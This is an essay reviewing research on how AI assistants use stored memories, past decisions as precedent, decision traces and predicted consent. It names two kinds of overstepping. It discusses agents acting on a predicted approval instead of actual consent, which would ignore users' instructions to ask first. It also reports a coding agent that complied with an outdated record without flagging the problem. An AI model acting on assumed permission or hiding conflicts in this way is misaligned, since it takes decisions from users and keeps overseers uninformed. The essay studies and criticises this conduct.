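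*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler approach that has become common as models have been able to read longer prompts. The assistant puts its whole memory at the start of every conversation, so the model has to do all the filtering.

With either approach, the old preference and the new request end up as text in the same prompt. "Likes large, dark furniture" looks much like an instruction, and the model may follow it as one. Retrieval can make this more likely. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who asks for audio to help them sleep. Because the request is about audio, the system retrieves a note that the user likes music with a strong rhythm, and the model recommends fast tracks.

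### Ignoring a preference that doesn't apply

Feng and colleagues built a test, RPEval, to measure how often this happens. Each item pairs a short everyday request with a stored preference. The model must decide whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside more general suggestions, or let it determine the answer. The researchers generated 8,255 pairs with help from GPT-4.1, checked more than 1,000 by hand and kept 953.

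When the preference should have been ignored, people ignored it in 86 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 38 per cent, GPT-4.1 in 28, GPT-5 in 12 and Qwen2.5-7B in 6, even though the prompt told the models to judge whether the preference applied. Most of the models did much better when the preference should have determined the answer, and GPT-4.1 was correct in 96 per cent of those cases. When they had to judge several preferences at once, people got all of them right 73 per cent of the time, and no model did so more than 6 per cent of the time.

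These figures come from multiple-choice questions, so they may overstate the harm. A model that wrongly chooses to use a preference alongside general suggestions might mention it only briefly in a real answer. But Feng and colleagues found the same tendency when they had the models write full answers. The models rarely failed to use a useful preference, but they often narrowed an answer to fit an irrelevant one or added unnecessary suggestions.

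Feng and colleagues also claim that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The pattern holds among the three larger models, but Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest, did worst of all. Four models are too few to establish a trend.

Their remedy is to have the model consider how the user would have phrased the request. If i is a possible intent, q the request and m the stored memory, Bayes' rule gives

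P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

Suppose the user's history suggests a 70 per cent chance that they want rhythmic music and a 30 per cent chance that they want something calm. Someone who wanted rhythmic music might ask for "something to help me sleep", say, 2 per cent of the time, and someone who wanted calm audio 30 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities for each intent gives 0.014 for rhythmic music and 0.09 for calm audio, so the chance that the user wants something calm is about 87 per cent. In practice, Feng and colleagues have the model rank the possible intents on each factor and add the ranks, since it can't estimate the probabilities directly.

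In tests on failures from a large commercial assistant, the method handled every preference correctly in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for an ordinary prompt. A prompt that just reminded the model to check whether each preference applied did so in 13 per cent.

### Jokes for the loan officer

A stored preference can also suit the user but not the person reading the answer. Someone who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat probably doesn't want them in a letter asking a court clerk for more time. Yoon and colleagues tested ten models on cases like this, using profiles of ten invented users. Each profile had about 152 facts, five of which were preferences about writing, such as a humorous tone, bold text or a nickname. For each user, the models wrote 39 formal messages to recipients such as tax officials and insurance agents, with the whole profile in the prompt.

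Human annotators decided which preferences suited each message, and a language model checked which ones appeared in the results. The models applied between 38 and 86 per cent of the preferences they should have left out. One wrote a loan application that began "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Mistral 7B had the lowest rate, but it also applied only half of the suitable preferences. GPT-5.2 had the best balance, applying 41 per cent of the unsuitable preferences and 87 per cent of the suitable ones.

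All ten models could state the preferences when asked, so poor recall wasn't the cause. Letting models reason before writing didn't help. In the two model families where Yoon and colleagues compared versions with and without reasoning, the reasoning version applied more preferences of both kinds.

But it helped a great deal to tell the model to use only preferences that suited the task:

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied, ordinary prompt | With the instruction | Suitable preferences applied, ordinary prompt | With the instruction |
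|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

So at least some of these models could identify a joke as out of place, but applied the stored preference anyway until told otherwise. The similar reminder in RPEval didn't help, perhaps because it is harder to see that a taste in music is irrelevant to sleep than that emojis don't belong in a tax letter. Yoon and colleagues deliberately kept only clear cases, and models may do worse on borderline ones.

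### Newer models and real users

It isn't clear that newer models are better at this. In RPEval, GPT-5 was worse than the older GPT-4.1 at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The models in BenchPreS are mostly newer than those in RPEval, but the two tests are too different for their scores to be compared.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested some later models with 87 participants, who each built a profile from their own ChatGPT history and recent experiences. They then compared pairs of answers to questions they had really asked, one using nine retrieved memories and the other using none. With an ordinary prompt, they preferred the answer with memory 39 per cent of the time and the one without it 42 per cent, and otherwise rated them about the same. When the prompt encouraged the model to use memories whenever possible, they preferred the answer without memory by 49 per cent to 35.

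With the ordinary prompt, the result depended heavily on the model. Participants preferred the answer with memory by 48 per cent to 36 for Claude Opus 5 and by 44 to 35 for GPT-5.2, but preferred the answer without memory by 60 to 31 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For each person, the researchers chose the 15 pairs where memory had changed the answer most, so these figures don't show how memory affects a typical answer. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68 per cent of the time, so a gap as small as 39 to 42 means little. Still, the study gives no reason to assume that people like an answer more because it draws on their past.

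Making assistants use memory less would worsen another problem, which is that they often fail to act on information they can recall. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) describe an assistant that learns of a user's peanut allergy while polishing an email and later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. They tested whether 16 memory systems could recall 1,000 facts and preferences and use them in situations where they mattered. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its prompt, acted on about two-thirds of what it could recall. This may be an underestimate, because an answer counted only if it took the information into account better than the same model's answer without memory. Systems were worst at acting on preferences related to health and therapy.

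An allergy differs from a taste for dark furniture because it matters to almost any request for food, whatever the user wants to eat. An assistant would do better to store an allergy as a limit on what it may recommend than as another preference.

### Requests that refer to the past

Sometimes the user does want the assistant to follow the record. Someone who asks for "a book in the genre I usually enjoy" has made their past preference part of their present intent. PersonaTrail, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, has 2,524 requests like this from 200 synthetic users, whose browsing histories come from software agents visiting real websites. About half the requests are for something the user usually likes, and the others are for a page from a particular past visit.

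Yang and colleagues checked whether a program could identify the user's preference just by counting. The program picked the most frequent action in the user's history:

| Method | Help given | Correct, one website | Correct, several websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent action | None | 6.9% | 13.2% |
| Most frequent action | The relevant visits | 41.4% | 39.9% |
| Most frequent action | The relevant visits and the kind of preference | 86.0% | 77.6% |
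| Language model (Qwen3.6-27B) | None | 61.9% | 67.0% |

Counting actions failed at first because the most frequent ones were mostly clicks on search buttons, menus and cookie banners. Even within the relevant visits, these clicks often outnumbered the ones that expressed a taste. A user who repeatedly chose both "Mystery" and "Ratings > 6.0" on a film site had two preferences, and only the request could show which one mattered. Counting worked once someone had supplied the relevant visits and the kind of preference, such as genre, but identifying those was most of the inference.

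Yang and colleagues then tested six models on the full task, which also required finding the right page on a live website. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3.6-27B. For requests about preferences, the models succeeded 2 per cent of the time or less without any history. With the researchers' memory system, they completed 22 to 63 per cent of the tasks limited to a single website and 6 to 26 per cent of those that spanned several.

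These results show that history is essential when a request can't be understood without it, as the researchers intended, but not how often real requests are like this. Each synthetic user also has one stable preference of each kind, so PersonaTrail can't test whether an agent notices a changed preference. In its tests on longer histories, success generally fell as the history grew.

### Adding facts about the present

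An assistant may also need facts about the present that are in neither the request nor the customer's history, such as whether a bed is in stock. Askour and Merimi tested whether giving a model more such facts helps. They used the catalogue of a large furniture retailer in Saudi Arabia and invented two customers with different purchase histories. Both made the same request, to renovate a bedroom and make it feel more spacious.

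The researchers included or omitted each of five facts in the prompt, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They classed two facts as relevant: a competitor's promotion on bedroom furniture and a trend for mirrors on TikTok. The other three concerned a problem with candles in summer, a bankrupt sofa supplier and surplus wallpaper. The researchers ran each combination five times for each of two customers, making 320 runs, and each run produced a list of 25 products.

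They scored each list from 0 to 1 for how well it served the request, reflected the relevant facts and obeyed the shop's rules, and averaged the three scores. Each relevant fact raised the average by 0.023 and each irrelevant one lowered it by 0.034. Neither effect seems to be due to chance, but both are small. The best combinations of facts scored 0.94 for one customer and 0.92 for the other, compared with 0.88 and 0.76 when the model got all five.

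The irrelevant fact about wallpaper did the most harm, lowering the score by 0.060. Wallpaper was outside the service's scope, but the model searched for it and included it in its final lists. The model largely ignored the fact about the sofa supplier. It had instructions throughout to disregard irrelevant facts, so it seems risky to give a model everything and rely on it to choose what is relevant.

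The lists still suited a bedroom, so a customer might not have noticed anything wrong. But adding facts made the searches less consistent. Two runs with the same prompt overlapped by about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 without any added facts, and by between 0.12 and 0.14 with four or five.

The experiment is narrow, with two constructed customers and one request, and nearly all the evidence comes from one small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers also ran 50 cases on GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model. They report that the results were in the same direction but don't say how large the effects were. No real customer judged the recommendations.

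The scoring also favoured the relevant facts. A list got credit for including mirrors and certain beds and nightstands, so a fact that led the model to show more of these would tend to raise the score. It is debatable whether a competitor's promotion matters to someone who wants a small room to feel larger. The evidence that irrelevant facts did harm is more convincing, especially where the model broke the shop's rules. But all five facts were about the retailer and the market, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about irrelevant notes on a customer's past.

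### Letting the model decide when to look

A person's history can also resolve an ambiguous request. A reader who highlights a technical term may want a definition, a comparison or the term's origin, and what they wanted before may show which. In *IntPro*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide in each case whether to consult the person's history.

When the model chooses to look up past cases, it first writes one or more guesses about the person's intent, with reasons. The system then searches for cases whose written explanations resemble those guesses. This finds more cases with the same intent than searching with the highlighted text or the text around it.

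In training, the model attempts each case eight times. Let α be the share of attempts that are correct, and let p₁ and p₀ be the model's chances of being correct with and without the history. The reward favours looking when

p₁ − p₀ > α − ½

If the model gets seven of the eight attempts right, consulting the history is worthwhile only if it raises the model's chance of being right by more than 37.5 percentage points. If the model gets only one right, consulting the history earns a higher reward even if it makes the model somewhat less accurate. This encourages the model to explore the history in cases it keeps getting wrong.

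Liu and colleagues tested the method on passages that 23 readers had highlighted, lines from scripted conversations, and posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. The table gives the results for their model based on Qwen3-4B. The last two rows follow from their figures for how often the model was right with the history, without it, and under at least one of those conditions.

| | Highlighted passages | Scripted conversations | Weibo posts |
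|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, never looking | 48.7% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correct, always looking | 45.4% | 66.8% | 77.2% |
| Correct, model decides | 51.4% | 69.7% | 79.6% |
| How often it looked | 12.0% | 19.8% | 45.1% |
| Looking would correct a wrong answer | 8.8% | 9.2% | 10.1% |
| Looking would spoil a right answer | 12.2% | 9.6% | 8.4% |

Always checking the history did slightly worse than never checking it on two of the three sets, because the history introduced more errors than it corrected. Letting the model decide when to check was better than either policy on all three. It also beat checking at random equally often, by 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points, so the model had learned something about when history helps.

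In one scripted conversation, "You are really good" could have been sarcastic, but four earlier lines of praise from the same character helped the model interpret it correctly as praise. In another, a character said "Just do nothing" as advice. The model interpreted this correctly without the history, but changed its answer to opposition when given retrieved lines full of denials. In a third example, a reader highlighted a term and wanted a definition. The model predicted this correctly at first, but after it was given a past case with a nearly identical term, "cyber kill chain", it changed its prediction to a request for historical background.

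The gains are modest, and the comparison may overstate them, since Liu and colleagues took a model trained to choose whether to look at the history and forced it to look either every time or never. The history was also unusually good because every past case came with a label for the person's intent, which Anscombe's detective couldn't have supplied and most assistants' logs don't contain. The test measured only whether the model identified the intent, not whether an assistant then gave a better answer.

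Better decisions about when to consult the history could add at most another 6 to 7 percentage points. The model was wrong both with and without the history in 14 to 42 per cent of cases, depending on the set. In those cases, an assistant would have needed a better model or an answer from the person.

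## When a past decision is treated as a rule

Suppose a new discount manager inherits the log but can't ask her predecessor what the decisions in it were meant to achieve. A customer then requests 20 per cent off because customer 2208 got it last year. The new manager needs to know what the company's earlier decisions commit it to, because knowing what her predecessor wanted wouldn't settle the request.

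A precedent is a past decision used as a reason to decide a new case the same way. Courts, parents and employers all rely on precedent, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, there is no consensus on why precedents have force, or even on whether that force is rational. The usual arguments for following precedent are that people can plan around consistent decisions and that treating similar customers differently is unfair. Someone who accepts both arguments still has to decide which cases are similar.

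### Many rules fit the same decisions

Suppose the log records three yes-or-no facts about each request: whether there had been an outage, whether the customer was long-standing, and whether the discount was above 10 per cent. That makes 2³ = 8 kinds of request. If the log has decisions on three of them, a rule can match the whole log and either approve or refuse each of the other five, so 2⁵ = 32 rules fit. For any kind of request that isn't in the log, 16 of these rules approve it and 16 refuse it. With ten facts there are 1,024 kinds of request, and 2⁹²⁴ rules fit a log that covers 100 of them.

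Most of these rules are silly, and people dismiss them because they know roughly why companies give discounts. But sensible rules can conflict too. Suppose the company's policy caps discounts at 10 per cent, and the old manager made an exception for customer 2208 because of an outage. The entry reads "customer 2208, 20 per cent, approved". It would read the same if the company had raised the cap to 20 per cent for everyone. Customers who had no outage should get the 20 per cent discount too if the approval followed a new rule, but are still limited to 10 per cent if it was an exception.

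### The reason model

Lamond (2005) argues in *Do precedents create rules?* that legal precedents don't create rules. Judges often "distinguish" an earlier case, declining to follow it because the new case differs in a relevant way. This is hard to explain if the earlier case created an ordinary rule, since a rule is supposed to apply whenever its conditions are met. Lamond proposes instead that the earlier court decided how the reasons balanced in that case, and later courts must assume it decided correctly.

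The philosopher John Horty developed this idea into a formal theory called the reason model. It describes a case by its factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. In the notation of *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), a precedent is a triple

c = (s, X, x)

where s is the set of factors present, x is the outcome, and X is the reason. The reason consists of some or all of the factors in s that favour x, namely those that the judge considered sufficient to outweigh everything on the other side.

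The decision therefore ranks X above all the opposing factors in the case taken together. It also follows that X outweighs any smaller selection of those opposing factors, and that adding further favourable factors to X can't make it weaker. In symbols, a set of opposing factors Y ranks below a set of favourable factors W,

Y < W

whenever every factor in Y was present in s and W includes all of X. A later decision is allowed if the ranking it implies doesn't contradict the rankings already set. Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes courts as gradually building up a shared ranking of reasons, each contributing a little when it decides a case.

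Suppose the first request comes from a long-standing customer who suffered an outage and wants 20 per cent off. The outage and the customer's loyalty favour approval, and the fact that the discount is above the cap favours refusal. The manager approves it and records the outage as the reason. This sets the priority

{above cap} < {outage}

The second request has the same three factors, but this customer also has unpaid invoices. The manager may refuse it and give the unpaid invoices as the reason, which sets the priority

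{outage, long-standing} < {unpaid invoices}

The two decisions are consistent because the manager didn't compare an outage with unpaid invoices in the first one. The manager could also have approved the second request, but couldn't have refused it just because the discount exceeded the cap, since they had ranked the outage above the cap in the first decision.

The refusal now binds the company too. If another customer has had an outage and hasn't paid, the company must refuse unless the customer has something else in their favour, such as a billing error that caused the debt.

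Lawyers more often describe this as narrowing a rule. The first decision creates the rule "approve after an outage", and the second changes it to "approve after an outage unless the customer has unpaid invoices". On the usual account, a later court may only add conditions to a rule, and the new version must still give the same outcomes in earlier cases. The manager couldn't narrow the rule to "approve after an outage if the discount is within the cap", because that would reverse the first decision. Horty proves that narrowing rules within these limits permits the same decisions as the reason model.

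### Deleting the reason

Suppose the company keeps the facts and outcome of the first request but loses the reason. The table shows what that one decision would require for four later requests, all for discounts above the cap.

| Later request | Recorded reason: outage | Recorded reason: long-standing customer | No recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage, long-standing customer | Must approve | Must approve | Must approve |
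| Outage, new customer | Must approve | Free to decide | Free to decide |
| No outage, long-standing customer | Free to decide | Must approve | Free to decide |
| Outage, long-standing customer, unpaid invoices | Free to decide | Free to decide | Free to decide |

The last column assumes that both favourable factors were necessary, which turns the reason model into what Horty called the result model. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that under the result model, a precedent forces the same outcome only when the new case is at least as strong for the winning side. This is a cautious way to read a log without reasons, but the company loses its commitment to new customers who suffer an outage, a commitment the old manager may have intended.

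Software that imitates logged decisions or retrieves similar cases usually gives an answer for the long-standing customer who had no outage, even though the first decision doesn't determine what that answer should be.

The reason model also has limits, because someone has to identify the factors and decide which side each one favours. The past decisions also have to be consistent, and real ones may not be. In an example about trade secrets, *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* describes a pair of cases where the defendant won the second even though the plaintiff's position was stronger than in the first. The discount log may contain the same problem, since the old manager refused 4 of the 40 requests that followed an outage. Unless other factors counted against those four customers, no consistent ranking fits all 40 decisions.

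Finally, a consistent ranking can be unjust. An organisation that has always ranked a bad reason above a good one can follow its precedents faithfully and keep treating people badly.

### Two systems that copied past selections

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, who helped select students at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first round of selection. He wanted to save time and make the process more consistent. He studied how he and his colleagues chose, and adjusted the program until it agreed with the selection panel on 90 to 95 per cent of applicants. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

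In 1986 two doctors who taught at the school, Joseph Collier and Aggrey Burke, reported their concerns to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. The Commission's 1988 report found that the program deducted 3 points on average for being a woman and could deduct 15 for having a non-European name. As many as 60 of at least 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview as a result.

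The program had copied the panel's bias. St George's admitted more students with non-European names than most other London medical schools, so some of those schools may have discriminated more. But selectors at those schools hadn't written their preferences into a program, where the Commission could read how many points were attached to a name.

The agreement test missed the bias and also rewarded it. If Franglen had removed both penalties and this had changed the result for 60 of 2,000 applicants, agreement with the panel could have fallen by up to 3 percentage points, and the fairer program would have looked less accurate.

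Amazon's recruiting tool learned its penalties from data. Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters in October 2018 that the company had been working since 2014 on software to score job applicants from one to five stars. Its engineers built 500 models for different jobs and places, using résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men.

By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the software wasn't rating applicants for technical jobs fairly. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and résumés from graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. The engineers made the models neutral towards particular terms, but they couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

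Dastin relied on unnamed people who knew about the project. Amazon told him that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Besides being biased, the software often recommended unqualified people. Because the training data came from past applicants, the models may have reflected who used to apply to Amazon as well as whom the company preferred.

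Both organisations wanted to find people who would do well, and past selections are evidence of who will do well only to the extent that the selectors chose well. If a program is tested on how often it agrees with the selectors, it scores as highly for copying their prejudice as for copying their expertise. St George's could have checked the program's scores against students' later results, but it had no results for the applicants it had rejected.

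Requiring panel members to record a reason for each rejection might have helped a little. They would hardly have written "foreign name", so a program limited to the recorded reasons couldn't have used names directly. But panel members might have written "weak personal statement" instead, and applied that standard more harshly to some applicants than to others.

### Context graphs

A recent proposal is to have software record the reason for each decision when it is made. In December 2025, Jaya Gupta and Ashu Garg, investors at the venture-capital firm Foundation Capital, argued in *AI's trillion-dollar opportunity* that business software stores what a company decided but not why.

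Their main example resembles the discount log. An AI agent proposes a 20 per cent discount for a renewing customer, but company policy caps discounts at 10 per cent unless someone approves an exception for poor service. The agent finds three serious incidents, an open complaint from the customer threatening to cancel, and a similar exception that a vice-president approved last quarter. It sends the request to finance, which approves it. The sales database then records only "20% discount".

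Gupta and Garg want the software that runs the agent to save a decision trace. The trace would hold the information the agent gathered, the policy it applied, the exception, the person who approved it and the result. Over time, links between traces, customers, incidents and policies would form what they call a context graph, which agents could search for precedents. They expect this to let companies audit their agents' decisions and stop working out the same awkward case every few months. People would approve each decision at first, and the company could automate more as similar cases accumulated.

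The essay gives examples of these benefits but doesn't measure them, and its authors have a financial interest in the idea. It praises Maximor, a start-up that automates accounting work, and the same two authors wrote an article on Foundation Capital's website about the firm's investment in Maximor. The idea may also be less new than it sounds. Forrester's *We've Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years* argues that many disciplines have long been building parts of such a graph.

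In *What are decision traces in a context graph?*, Stegeman shows how one version works. He works for Neo4j, which sells database software for storing these graphs. The developer's code opens a trace when an agent starts a task, adds the agent's stated thoughts and search results, and closes it with the outcome. Before making a similar decision, the agent retrieves a few earlier traces. Stegeman expects a refund request with the same details as an earlier one to get the same answer.

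His sample code retrieves three traces using only the phrase "Handle refund request", which fits ordinary refunds and exceptions equally well. His example begins with a refund that an agent approved outside the standard time frame, but the sample trace wrongly records it as eligible within the 30-day window. Anyone who later found that trace would take the exception for a routine approval.

### Missing, late and outdated reasons

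Traces capture only decisions that pass through the software. Gupta and Garg themselves complain that vice-presidents approve discounts on video calls. An agent that later processes the discount can record that the vice-president approved it, but not why.

Software teams have tried for years to write down their decisions by hand. An architecture decision record (ADR) is a short document that explains a design choice, its background and its consequences. Michael Nygard proposed the format in 2011. According to the blog post *The ADR your agent never read* (tianpan.co, 2026), writing one took a motivated engineer about half an hour and mostly benefited strangers in the future, and only the best teams kept it up.

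Gaps in the records can make a search for precedents misleading. Suppose 100 customers with no special circumstances ask for 20 per cent off. Sales staff refuse 90 on the phone and record nothing. They grant the other 10 an exception, which requires a form. A search will find 10 approvals and no refusals. Gupta and Garg want a trace from every run of an agent. That would help once agents handle all the requests, but it wouldn't recover refusals that people gave on the phone.

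When people do record their reasons, they often do it afterwards. *Decision capture for AI coding agents*, from Brief, a company that sells a tool for this purpose, says that they write from memory and that this is the first job they drop when a deadline approaches. An inaccurate reason can be worse than none. If the manager who typed "loyal customer" was really thinking about the outage, the company will follow the table's long-standing-customer column instead of its outage column. It will then owe a discount to long-standing customers who had no outage, and nothing to new customers who had one.

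Even an accurate reason may no longer apply, so many teams give each decision record a status. *Architecture Decision Record*, a guide on software developer Martin Fowler's website, recommends "proposed", "accepted" and "superseded", with a link from each superseded record to its replacement. If Duncan Davidson's experience in *Coding agents love decision records* is typical, agents need this information even more than people do. One of his coding agents found an accepted record that required an outdated way of storing data. The agent built an extra layer of software to make a new feature comply, and didn't point out the problem. Davidson now tells his agents to treat superseded records only as history, and to stop and discuss any conflict between a task and an accepted record.

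*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Assunção, 2026) tested how much harm outdated guidance does, using three outdated instructions from real software projects, such as a test command that no longer worked. Two models did 22 maintenance tasks with the outdated instruction, a corrected one or none, for a total of 732 runs. The models followed outdated instructions when these were relevant to the task, sometimes even though correct information was available elsewhere. With the outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made roughly two more tool calls per run than with the corrected one, an increase of about a third. The other two instructions caused no detectable extra work.

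The agents generally recovered from the failures that followed, but none of them corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would have the same problem. Discounts might be a harder case, because a command that points to a missing folder produces an error, while a discount under last year's policy goes through without any sign of a problem.

A rule marked "accepted" may still not apply to a given case. The current version of a purchasing rule, for example, may cover only orders below a certain value. In *DNative-Twin*, Pang, Xie and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a rule is valid from whether it applies. They suggest storing each rule's scope and preconditions in a form that software can check, and sending the case to a person when nobody can state the conditions that precisely.

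### Exceptions reused as policy

In January 2026, FlexRule, a company that sells software for writing out decision rules, published the most direct criticism of context graphs. FlexRule gives the example of a vice-president who approves a 30 per cent discount because a client has had bad service. A month later, an agent handling a similar client finds this approval and suggests 30 per cent again. FlexRule argues that a trace should serve as a receipt for a decision, and that companies should write down their policies instead of having agents infer them from past decisions.

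Gupta and Garg could reply that their trace would include the bad service. An agent that read it properly would offer the second client the discount only if that client had also had bad service. Under the reason model, this would be a correct use of precedent, and arguably a fair one. Their proposal to "turn exceptions into precedent" is defensible as long as the agent compares reasons. An agent that matches clients by size and industry would make the mistake FlexRule describes, even if the trace included the reason.

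FlexRule's alternative has a problem that Aristotle observed in laws. They have to be general, so they will sometimes give the wrong answer in a case that the lawmaker didn't foresee. A company that writes "no discount above 10 per cent" will still need exceptions, and will have to decide whether each one sets a precedent. It could use a field to record, when it makes the exception, whether the decision should guide later cases and, if so, until when. The vice-president could then mark the Friday discount as a one-off.

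### When the supporting facts change

A decision may also become wrong because a fact behind it has changed, even if the policy stays the same. If a supplier becomes ineligible, for example, a company may need to revise its choice of supplier, its budget and its scheduled reminders. A graph that links each decision to the facts behind it could show which decisions to revisit.

*When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, a November 2026 experiment by Paul Deepakraj Retinraj of Scale AI, tested this on 120 artificial workflows in purchasing, scheduling and resource allocation. An agent read the relevant records and made a plan containing several decisions. A language model then used the plan and those records to build a graph of which decisions depended on which facts. The facts changed four times, and after each change the system followed the graph's links to find the decisions that might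 be affected and recomputed only those.

Retinraj compared this with four other methods: recomputing every decision from all the current facts, keeping a running summary of the facts, retrieving facts and decisions by matching keywords, and using a graph with the correct links already supplied. He counted a plan as correct only if every decision in it was right.

| Method | Correct plans, GPT-6 Luna | Correct plans, GPT-6.1 Sol |
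|---|---|---|
| Recompute everything | 99.4% | 100% |
| Running summary | 61.1% | 99.6% |
| Keyword retrieval | 24.8% | 24.3% |
| Graph built by the model | 87.6% | 73.3% |
| Graph with correct links supplied | 98.0% | 100% |

The graph built by the model reduced the number of decisions to review from about 15 to fewer than 6, but it led to many more wrong plans than recomputing everything. Because building the graph also cost money, the total cost fell by only 3 per cent with Luna and 10 per cent with Sol.

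The supplied graph did well, so the main weakness was in the links the models had found. An agent that had found one eligible supplier had no need to read about the others, so its graph had the same gap as the purchasing record that covered only supplier A. Sol's initial plans were all correct, but Sol read fewer of the relevant records than Luna, and its graphs missed more links. A record can therefore be good enough to justify a decision but not to revise it.

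Missing links reduced accuracy far more than irrelevant ones. In a test on 30 of the workflows, Retinraj deleted about 30 per cent of the links, and neither model produced a correct plan. When he added irrelevant links, the models reviewed more decisions but were about as accurate as before. When he had the system review only the decisions directly linked to a changed fact, and not the decisions that depended on those, accuracy fell to 9.2 per cent.

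He then gave the model a list of all the available records and their field names, but not their contents, while it built the graph. On 60 new workflows, Sol reached 100 per cent, the same as when it recomputed everything, at 4 per cent lower cost. Luna still reached only 84.8 per cent, compared with 99.6 per cent when it recomputed everything.

Even a complete set of links can't reveal a change that nobody recorded. Pang and colleagues describe two purchases that an agent approved. For one, the agent had current information and a successful budget check. For the other, it had an outdated supplier alert, the budget check had timed out, and someone had informally overridden the process. In one of their tests, a detector that used only the structure of the graph classed all 40 unrecorded timeouts as harmless. In another, there were 90 cases that the system should have left unresolved. It recognised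 none of them with the graph alone, 60 when it also had information about the conditions of each run, and all 90 when it had the results of verification checks too.

Retinraj's workflows were simpler than most real decisions. Each one had explicit rules and exactly one right answer, and the method that recomputed everything received every relevant fact. Recomputing everything, including the initial plan and all four updates, cost less than 3 cents per workflow even with the more expensive model, so accepting wrong plans to save a tenth of that would make little sense. A company with thousands of decisions that people made by judgment couldn't redo them all so cheaply, and would have more reason to use a graph to choose which ones to review. But its graph would also be more likely to have missing links, because people would never have recorded many of their reasons.

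## Predicted consent and when to ask

A record of the reasons behind past decisions does not by itself give a company permission for the next one. Suppose an agent has taken over the Friday lunch orders and pays with the receptionist's company card. She might tell it to order from B this Friday for £140, which is consent to a particular action. She might tell it to order Friday lunch from A or B for up to £150 until further notice, which is consent to a class of actions. Or she might say nothing, and the agent might predict from her past orders, with probability 0.97, that she would agree if asked.

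In the last case she hasn't consented to anything. Consent is something a person does, and it makes an action acceptable that would otherwise wrong them. A forecast that she would agree may be accurate, but she has done nothing. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point in 1973 about hypothetical contracts. Suppose a man doesn't know his painting is valuable, and would have sold it for $100 on Monday if anyone had offered. On Tuesday he learns its value. It would be unfair to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday.

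The difference also matters in practice, because the receptionist can't withdraw a permission she doesn't know the agent has assumed. If she approved an order that turns out badly, she shares the responsibility, but if the agent only predicted her approval, whoever set it up to act on predictions is responsible.

Even when a user has consented to a class of actions, the agent still has to predict which actions she meant to include. If a retirement party falls on a Friday, for example, the agent has to guess whether she meant "Friday lunch" to cover it.

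### Trivial matters

People borrow a pen from a colleague's desk without asking, and the colleague rarely minds. When so little is at stake, being asked every time is more of a nuisance than an occasional wrong guess, so most people would rather not be asked. Requiring actual consent in such cases would make them worse off by their own standards.

This seems right about pens, but someone still has to judge which matters are too small to need consent. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a restaurant that wants a phone number to complete a booking. Most people would share it, but someone who guards their number closely might refuse. Judging whether a matter is trivial therefore requires another prediction about the person. Small disclosures also add up, so a person who wouldn't mind one restaurant having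 her number may mind two hundred companies having it.

An assistant could instead ask her once which matters she considers trivial. One real permission would then replace a long series of guesses.

### Predicting permissions

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well software can predict this kind of answer in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. In each scenario, the assistant wanted personal data for a task, such as a social security number for a tax query. Participants could tell it to always share the data, share it but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share it, which separated consent to one action from consent to a class of actions.

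The predictor was OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model. It received the person's earlier answers and facts about them, such as their age and how much they valued privacy. It also received recommendations from a second model, which had learned from people who answered similarly. The combined system was right 85.1 per cent of the time. Without earlier answers from the person, it was right 66.9 per cent of the time, and answers from one to four earlier queries raised this by 10.8 percentage points.

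In Wu and colleagues' study, high-confidence predictions were 94.4 per cent accurate but covered only 25.9 per cent of the requests. The user would have to decide the rest. The system was right on about 82 per cent of those, as implied by its overall accuracy.

As a baseline, a program that always shared would have been right 69.3 per cent of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 answers in the test allowed sharing. That is slightly better than the system did without a history, but the program would have got every refusal wrong.

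The test included only "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of what participants chose. In the rest, participants had told the assistant to ask them next time. An assistant that predicted their next answer and acted on it would ignore that instruction, however accurate the prediction.

The scenarios were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when their real data are at risk. Some answers were probably also mistakes. The researchers included data that the tasks didn't need, and when participants wrongly thought such data were necessary, they agreed to share them about 78 per cent of the time. A system could correctly predict that someone would agree in such a case, even though that person might refuse if they understood the request.

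### When past answers conflict

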